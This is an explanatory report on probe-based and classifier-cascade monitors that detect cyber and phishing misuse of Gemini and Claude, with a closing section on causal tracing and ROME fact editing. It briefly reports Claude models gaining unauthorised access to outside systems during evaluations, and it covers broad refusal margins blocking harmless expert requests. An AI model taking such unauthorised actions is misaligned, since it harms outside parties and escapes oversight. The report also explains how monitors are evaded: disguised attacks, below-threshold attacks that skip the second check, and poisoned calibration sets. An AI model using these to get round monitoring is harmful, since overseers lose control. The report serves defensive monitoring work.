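The selected probe flagged a smaller share of harmless security questions than Flash did, but that share was nearly ten times its 0.7% rate on ordinary short prompts. For a security firm whose staff ask such questions all day, the rate on security questions matters much more. That rate is a rough estimate, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 149 questions, of which the probe flagged ten. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

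The selected probe missed about twice as many attacks spread over a conversation as Flash did. Its training data included only 41 such attacks, which may explain part of the difference. The moving average probe was much better at catching them, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. This is the least encouraging result for detecting phishing campaigns, which also unfold over several steps.

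Disguised attacks still got past every monitor that Kramár and colleagues tested.

Some of the differences between the best probes may be due to chance. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected design beat one of its closest rivals in only 51% of cases. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best, produced that rival. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and independently produced a design that takes the largest value over the tokens. However, the search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so its result is a less strict test of whether short examples are enough.

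### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade runs the probe on every prompt and asks a language model only when the probe is unsure. It needs two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the cascade lets the prompt through.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the cascade flags it.
- In between, Flash reads the prompt and decides.

To find good thresholds, the researchers began with a policy that sends every prompt to Flash. They ranked the prompts by probe score, then gradually let the probe decide more of them, clearing prompts from the lowest score up and flagging prompts from the highest score down. At each step, they chose whichever end added the least error per Flash call avoided. Sometimes the error fell, because the probe correctly classified a prompt that Flash had misclassified.

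The best setting had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. An appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. If every call costs the same, sending 8% costs about a twelfth as much as sending them all. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash roughly 2% of prompts.

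The cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also compared settings on the test data, which tends to make the best one look slightly better than it is. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of its reasoning text.

### When attacks are rare

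Suppose a million prompts include 100 attacks and the selected probe works alone, flagging 0.7% of harmless prompts and missing 8.58% of attacks, as it did on short prompts in the test.

- It catches about 91 attacks.
- It also flags 0.7% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 7,000.
- About 1.3% of its flags are correct, since 91 ÷ 7,091 ≈ 0.013.

With the stricter threshold from the earlier weights, the probe would catch 83 attacks and raise 2,100 false alarms, so 3.8% of its flags would be correct. That percentage is three times as high, but still too low for blocking users automatically.

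The developer could add a second check that misses the same share of attacks as the probe but flags only 0.3% of harmless prompts, like Flash. The developer would then act only on prompts that both flag. If their errors are independent, the second check flags 91.42% of the 91 attacks that the probe caught, or about 84, and 0.3% of the probe's 7,000 false alarms, or 21. About 80% of the prompts that both flag would be attacks.

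Assuming that the two checks make independent errors is optimistic, because both classify the same text. Both are likely to misclassify a harmless question about the Equifax breach. If the prompts that the probe wrongly flagged were as difficult for Flash as the short security questions in the test, Flash would wrongly flag 14% of them. That would leave nearly 1,000 false alarms, and only about 8% of flags would be correct. In the worst case, the probe would already have flagged every harmless prompt that Flash gets wrong, leaving about 3,000 false alarms. A developer therefore has to measure how often the two checks make the same mistakes, because this can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

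The cascade in the Gemini experiments can flag a prompt without requiring the probe and Flash to agree. The probe can flag a prompt by itself if the score is high enough, and Flash can flag one whose score is too low for the probe to flag alone. This catches some attacks that a rule requiring agreement would miss, but Flash never checks false alarms with very high probe scores.

False alarms also add up for each user. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task with n checks as

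1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the false positive rate of a single check and the checks are independent. With p at 0.7% and 20 prompts in a session, the chance is 13%. If the errors are related, it can be anywhere from 0.7% to 14%. A rate that looks tiny per prompt could therefore affect a noticeable share of working sessions, especially for agents that make hundreds of calls.

### What a developer needs

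Unlike a language-model monitor, which needs only written instructions, a probe for phishing would need labelled examples. Experts would have to decide how to label a request that either a criminal or a penetration tester could have written. Google used 3,175 training examples, which suggests that the training set need not be large, but the 41 attacks spread over a conversation were probably too few.

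The examples also have to resemble real traffic. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detected malicious prompts with over 98% accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, which suggests they had learned superficial patterns. Smith and colleagues saw a much smaller drop in their test of harmful intent, so performance on one unfamiliar set is weak evidence of performance on another. Developers therefore need several test sets that differ from the training data in different ways, including ordinary traffic from each product where the probe will run.

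The rule for combining tokens has to suit the prompts that people will send. Adding a short instruction to the prompt may also improve any of these rules with little extra compute. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, and read the probe at the end of the instruction. They then removed the instruction from the model's memory so that it did not affect the answer. In tests with three open models, on collections of prompts left out of training, the instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about four percentage points. It also helped attention and MultiMax probes.

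Asking the model to choose between two meaningless classes, "A" and "B", improved the ranking about as much as asking whether the prompt was malicious. This result extends Tillman and Mossing's work on prompted probes and suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking the model to classify the prompt at all, whatever the classes are. David and Fomin do not claim that the resulting probe measures true harmfulness.

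Setting the threshold requires many harmless examples. Gao gives a minimum number for being 95% confident that the false positive rate will not exceed a chosen limit α:

number of examples ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − α)

The minimum is 59 examples for a limit of 5% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The examples have to be independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee that the probe will catch anything.

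Gao's own experiment suggests that a monitor's thresholds may not hold when the distribution of the data changes. The monitor used the activations of a small agent that had just received a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output to predict whether the agent would obey it. Its AUROC was 0.92. But thresholds intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7–20.0% on the test data, and one intended to give 5% caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao treats the result as inconclusive, having decided in advance that the test needed 40 such cases.

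### A new probe for each model

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how much updating a model harms its probes. Duan trained probes on two open models, then altered the models and left the probes unchanged. Storing the models' numbers less precisely, which makes the models cheaper to run, did little harm. But fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the type of fine-tuning.

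Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but in a different direction. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It compares the two model versions' activations on the same text and learns to convert the new activations into a form that works with the old probe. It worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe's AUROC can stay high after a model update while its false alarms increase. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined 16 updates to public models, using thresholds that had flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update. In the worst case, that rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed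 by at most 0.0058 in the main comparisons. For a million harmless prompts, the worst-case increase would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000.

A fairly simple remedy is for the developer to run a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first round. Realignment often failed to do this, even when it preserved the ranking, so a developer who uses Duan's repair should also reset the threshold.

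The stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2% of attacks. An entirely new model's activations may differ in length and meaning, so the developer has to train a new probe as well as set a new threshold.

### What the middle layer does and does not reveal

Kramár and colleagues probe one layer in the middle of Gemini, while Anthropic's later probes for Claude use every layer. Kramár and colleagues do not claim that Gemini computes its cyber skills in that layer, and they did not ablate or patch it to test whether its activations affect what Gemini can do. The Gemini probe, like Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful intent, responds to the request, regardless of how the model answers.

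Other evidence suggests that a monitor can work well without access to the computation that produced a behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from a new run in which the researchers had paraphrased the text, changed its formatting or added a message saying that it was a replay.

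The monitors that used the original activations consistently beat the best alternative, but by no more than 0.014 AUROC. So most of the useful information was also available when the model processed a similar text again. These monitors were more elaborate than Google's probes and had a different task, so the gap may be a different size for Google's probes. But the result is another reason not to assume that a layer where a probe works well is the place to remove a skill.

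## Anthropic's probes and classifiers for Claude

Anthropic also combines a probe with a language model. Its system can stop Claude partway through an answer, whereas the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues tested score only the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later adapted the approach to cyber attacks, which have more in common with phishing than such weapons do.

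Constitutional Classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tunes to detect forbidden content. Language models write the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the 2025 version by Sharma and colleagues, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer. The two classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%, which limited where Anthropic could use them.

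### Scoring an answer as Claude writes it

An answer can look harmless until someone reads it next to the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then rechecks the whole conversation as Claude writes its answer. Attackers found fewer ways past it than past a rebuilt version of the 2025 system, but it needed 50% more compute. A probe, like Google's, avoids most of this computation.

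For each token t, the probe joins the activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, ψ(t), and calculates

z(t) = W·ψ(t) + b,

where W is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned in training. A score above zero means that the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not.

As in Google's rolling-window probe, averaging keeps one odd token from raising the alarm. During training the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens:

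z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) ÷ 16

Once the probe is in use, it keeps a running average instead:

m(t) = (1 − β) × m(t−1) + β × z(t)

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old tokens lose influence. The system needs to store just the previous average instead of the last 16 scores.

The labels caused another difficulty. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange may begin with several paragraphs of ordinary chemistry. If a harmless exchange begins with the same paragraphs, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate for all of them, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token the weight

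w(t) = exp(z̄(t) ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z̄(u) ÷ τ) over every token u in the exchange).

They set τ to 1. The loss for an exchange is the weighted sum of the errors at its tokens. The error at token t is log(1 + exp(−z̄(t))) if the label is "harmful" and log(1 + exp(z̄(t))) if it is "harmless".

In an invented example, an exchange has only three averaged scores: −4, −4 and 3. The last gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.7 if all three scores counted equally, so rating the beginning as harmless barely raises the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 3.0 instead of 1.0. Training therefore heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm, which makes sense when one alarm is enough to cut off the rest of an answer. Averaging and weighting each made the probe more robust, and it did best with both.

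### How the probe compares with a separate model

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people recruited to attack the system) tried to get information about weapons. They set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as a classifier about three times that size, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

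The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. This is a problem for specialists, similar to the one Google's probe had with security questions.

Probes that used fewer layers always did worse, which is a good reason to read every layer. But combining evidence from the whole network into one score makes it harder to tell which layers carry the relevant information. The researchers did not use ablation to test whether the activations they read also cause Claude's harmful answers.

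Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

Adding a monitor that uses little compute to one that uses more is most useful when the two make different mistakes. The probe's ranking of the attacks differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' rankings differed from each other. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than any other pair. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to report the result, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, although equal weights did nearly as well for this pair.

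Because these exchanges were all attempted attacks, the result suggests that the two monitors miss different attacks, but it doesn't show whether they raise false alarms on different harmless requests.

### Making one decision from two scores

The production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's activations. It works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing.
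2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other model checks it.
3. If the score goes above the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses to continue if the result is too high.

The combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system stops any answer with a final score above zero. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the final score is −0.6 and Claude continues. If the probe's score rises to 6 and the classifier's stays at −5, the final score is about 1.05 and the system stops the answer, even though the classifier scored it as harmless. In Google's cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone decides the doubtful cases it receives. Averaging the scores keeps the probe's evidence, which helps if the two monitors detect different things.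 But an attack that the probe scores below its threshold never reaches the second model.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or 500 in every million exchanges. If 100 of those million exchanges sought forbidden help and the system caught them all, one refusal in five would be correct.

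The table compares this system with its predecessors. A "serious bypass" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Compute, relative to rebuilt 2025 version | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version, rebuilt | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
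| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (production) | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe's clear benefit is that it reduces the compute needed for monitoring. If the rebuilt 2025 version adds about as much compute as the original did, the production system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run Claude.

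Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but their rebuilt 2025 version refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The cascade of two language models refused less often than the production system does.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one serious bypass. With only one success, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes every other rate in the table. The rates are also hard to compare because the systems protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. No red-teamer found a method that worked on all eight questions against the production system. The official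 programme hadn't found one against the earlier two-model cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did.

### From weapons to cyber attacks

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that the model scored nearly 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The company concluded that its existing tests could no longer track Claude's progress in hacking, so it made better monitoring for cyber misuse a priority.

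On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced in *Zero Days* new probes designed specifically to detect cyber misuse by measuring the model's activations as it generates a response. Cyber Security News reports that there are six probes. Carlini and colleagues said Anthropic might start blocking malicious traffic in real time, and warned that this would obstruct some legitimate research and defence.

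Anthropic's next step was to monitor without blocking. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, only to carefully vetted partners who would use it to secure their systems. Anthropic describes the monitors as "probe classifiers" covering three categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, which are rarely harmless
- high-risk dual uses, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack
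- other dual uses, such as finding flaws, which are often harmless

The probes could flag activity in any of these categories, but they did not stop the partners' work. Anthropic said it planned to block prohibited uses, and many or most high-risk ones, in its publicly released models.

It did so in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these two models describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. The probe and classifier together determine whether to block. The next versions keep this arrangement, at least in outline, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes a safeguarded public configuration.

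"Classifier" can mean a probe, a separate language model or the whole system, so a monitor called a classifier may not read activations. Anthropic says that Fable 5's cyber safeguards use both a probe and a separate language model.

Anthropic trained these safeguards on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and on variations that resemble the attacks it worries about most. It then kept adding attacks from automated red-teamers, and it gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent. Google's experiment had very few training examples of attacks that develop over a conversation.

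The tests suggest that the system can recognise an attack from its overall pattern. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. 10a Labs, an outside tester, found that the safeguards responded to more than risky keywords and detected the operation once enough of its pieces appeared together.

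Waiting for several pieces delays the alarm. On ExploitBench, it came after an average of 27 turns. The model could use up to 300 turns, so this was early enough to interrupt most of a long attack. But a phishing agent might finish researching its targets and write its first emails in 27 turns.

An automated attacker built by Anthropic completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Claude Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyber attacks within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but it had not reliably completed a long attack when Anthropic published these interim results.

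### Where phishing falls

When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after a suspension, it published a detailed account of what the cyber classifiers should block. Anthropic sorts cyber uses into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, phishing that delivers malware | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, stealing credentials, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
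| Low-risk dual use | Researching people and systems from public sources, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure programming, analysing malware, security awareness training | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The scheme does not cover fraud and scams without malware "or other cyber context". Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block some of the activities it lists as out of scope, and does not consider others harmful. In its post, Anthropic does not specify which kinds of scam fall into each group, or whether the separate classifiers use probes.

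The email that appears to come from a company's IT department could fall into several of these categories. If the link installs malware, the request is prohibited. If a trainer wants the email for a staff exercise, the request is benign. A request from a penetration tester who has permission to use the email is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 blocks it despite the permission. A criminal's request for a fake login page is harder to classify, because credential theft is high-risk dual use but social engineering without a cyber context is out of scope.

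A complete campaign spans several categories. Looking up a ministry's staff is low-risk dual use, while building servers for an attack and copying stolen mail to the attacker's machines are prohibited. Most of what GTG-20006 did after choosing its targets would have fallen under the cyber rules at some point, even if its individual emails did not. But the rules may not cover a fraudster who sends fake invoices and never breaks into a system.

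This division makes practical sense because malware and stolen mailboxes are better evidence of an attack than friendly prose is. But it means that good results for Fable 5's cyber safeguards don't show that Anthropic has solved phishing. Showing that would require separate tests of scam requests, including those with no malicious link or code.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin". In effect, a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

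Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that attackers can trick them. A wider margin catches more of these cases. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that the false alarms would frustrate users. The system card adds that Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later.

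Google's researchers made nearly the opposite choice, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Both choices can be reasonable, because a developer with a much more dangerous model should accept more false alarms, especially if a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, and users are told which model answered. Programmers who use Anthropic's service directly get a refusal and a reason by default, but can choose the same fallback.

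The fallback model can be much less useful to defenders. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. A penetration tester who needs to know whether a flaw is really dangerous loses most of the newer model's advantage. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading security software to test it, but it blocks these techniques because it thinks they help attackers far more.

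People outside security complained too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, thezvi calls the range of biology questions that trigger the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. These figures concern science rather than cyber defence, but they show how often a wide margin can affect experts even when it rarely affects the public.

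Anthropic later moved the boundary for biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the classifier now triggers on far fewer harmless requests than at launch. The margin is therefore a policy the company can revise rather than a fixed property of the model.

The case for a wide margin is strongest when few other models have the skill being blocked. Anthropic reasons this way about software flaws, and tries to stop Fable 5 from finding them only when other widely available models can't. By the same reasoning, a wide margin around persuasive emails would achieve little, because open models already write them. Falling back to Opus 4.8 wouldn't help much unless its own safeguards stopped the request, since even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write emails that people clicked on.

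### From an alarm to a decision about a user

To use such a monitor, a developer needs a probe, a threshold, and a written definition of forbidden use that is detailed enough for two people to give the same request the same label. Anthropic's four categories come close to this definition for malware. For phishing, the definition should also state how to treat fake login pages, requests that mention a training exercise, and agents that send the email themselves.

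The response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much damage a mistake would do. A weak signal can justify a second automatic check, because the user never notices it. A stronger one can justify withholding a single answer or switching to another model. Banning someone takes away legitimate uses too, so it should require human review and normally a pattern of misuse.

Banning users after a single alarm would mostly punish heavy users. The production system has a 0.05% refusal rate. If all those refusals were independent mistakes, a harmless agent would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal in 1,000 exchanges. A reviewer would want to know whether the alarms concerned the same target, whether the user rephrased refused requests, and what the agent did next.

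When the text alone doesn't show whether a request is legitimate, information about the user can settle it. Anthropic says a legitimate security test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It directs people with dual-use cyber work to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, and gives Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. A phishing monitor could similarly treat a verified tester differently if the customer being tested had confirmed the job. However, small firms and independent researchers may find it harder to prove who they are, and a criminal may take over a verified account.

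Users also need a way to appeal. They can't contest a decision they don't know about, so Anthropic's notices and refusal categories are a useful start. A fair appeal would need a person with the authority to reverse the decision and a record of the exchange that triggered it. thezvi notes that Fable 5 users have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This could help with investigations and appeals, but it also reduces privacy. A successful appeal should correct the label in the training data as well as the user's account, or the probe may repeat the mistake.

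Monitoring should cover a developer's own staff and test runs as well as its customers. Anthropic reports that some Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cyber evaluations in 2026, while running without the cyber safeguards of its released models. Evaluators often have good reason to switch off blocking, because they want to measure what a model can do. They can still leave the probes on, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview's partners, and have someone ready to stop the run if a probe raises an alert.

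## Causal tracing and model editing

The probes that protect Gemini and Claude only read a signal, but a developer who wants to change what a model can do has to alter the model itself. The natural plan is to find the part that holds the capability and alter it. Researchers have tested this plan most thoroughly on simple facts, such as which city a landmark is in. A fact is much easier to study than phishing because it has one right answer and a single short prompt can test it.

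### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It looks for the activations that carry a fact while the model recalls it. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method uses three kinds of run:

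1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but copies one clean activation, for one token at one layer, back into the model. The later layers then run on the result.

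If P is the probability of the right answer in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of an activation = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

For almost the same prompt, another model, GPT-J, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the total. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer maps where the information can be found.

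Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention output. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

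From this, the researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding stored information about it, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in a single MLP. They treated this matrix, W, as a lookup table. Its input is a "key" k, a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and its output is a "value" Wk, which holds what the model recalls about that subject.

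Suppose someone wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the keys at the last token. This average is k*.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and barely changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that the key k* now produces v*.

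After the change, the output for any key k is

new output = Wk + (u·k) × (v* − Wk*),

where u is a list of weights that ROME scales so that u·k* = 1. The Space Needle's own key therefore produces exactly v*. ROME calculates u from statistics of the keys in Wikipedia text, in a way that keeps u·k small for other subjects. The method is "rank-one" because every key receives some multiple of the same correction.

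Meng and colleagues tested their edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as the one about Paris. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one 100% of the time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original prompt, but scored 40.4% on similar subjects.

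The researchers then applied ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to where tracing had found its strongest effects. They took this match as confirmation that they knew where the model stored facts. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, used tracing to decide which layers to edit. Some papers, including *Moir* (2026), still choose layers this way.

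### Testing the match one fact at a time

Average tracing effects and average editing success can peak in similar places even if the tracing result for a particular fact doesn't help in editing that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and chose 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, including some that peaked in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20.

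The researchers edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success by how far an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) ÷ (1 − P(before)).

They then asked how much of the variation in this score they could predict from which layer they edited, the fact's tracing effect at that layer, or both.

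| Used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

When the edited layer was already known, the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variation in edit success. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

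ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor results. But tracing was still a poor guide to where to edit when Hase and colleagues scored edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, and when they repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

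They also tested whether tracing might suit a different kind of edit. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, replacing it with whatever the model said in the corrupted run, and forcing the model to give the true answer despite the noise. They made these edits with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in results on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they used fine-tuning to force the true answer, a task that uses the same noisy input as tracing and has little practical use.

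The most important result for safety is that causal tracing did not help erase facts from a model, although one would expect it to if it shows where the model stores them.

Later work mostly agrees that the choice of edited layer predicts editing success better than tracing does. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found this again on more models, and proposes using gradients instead of tracing to choose the layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that the location found by tracing can depend on the wording. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find", and layer 20 for a sentence about the city's most iconic structure. Training can also change the location. In *Moir*, the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

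Three methods can agree on where a model recalls a fact and still not identify the best place to change it, so the mismatch is not just a flaw in tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in blanks instead of continuing text from left to right. Tracing, a gradient method and ablation of MLPs ranked the layers in nearly the same order in both models. In LLaDA, the tracing results also closely matched the layers where editing worked, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had fallen.

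### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing involve different questions. Researchers use tracing to find which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt. To edit the model, they need to know which weights to change so that it gives a different answer. Finding the activations does not necessarily identify those weights, or vice versa.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information held in another. A strong enough addition to the residual stream from layer 6 might outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute, or the other way round. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle MLPs. It is still a hypothesis, and Hase and colleagues note that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model, so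 it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing, which helped to reveal that MLPs in the early and middle layers contribute to recalling a fact at the last token of the subject's name. ROME also works better on average at that token than at others, so tracing was informative about which token to edit, even though it failed to identify the layer. However, Hase and colleagues acknowledge that comparing results fact by fact would give stronger evidence about the token than these averages do.

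They experimented with short prompts that had one-phrase answers, in two models that are small by current standards. They expected interpretability to sometimes help with editing, but warned against assuming that it does.

### An example with two signals

Restoring a signal and ablating it can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose, for example, that a system outputs the larger of two signals, p and q. Both are 1 in the clean run, and corrupting the input sets both to 0.

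| Run | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with p restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with p ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

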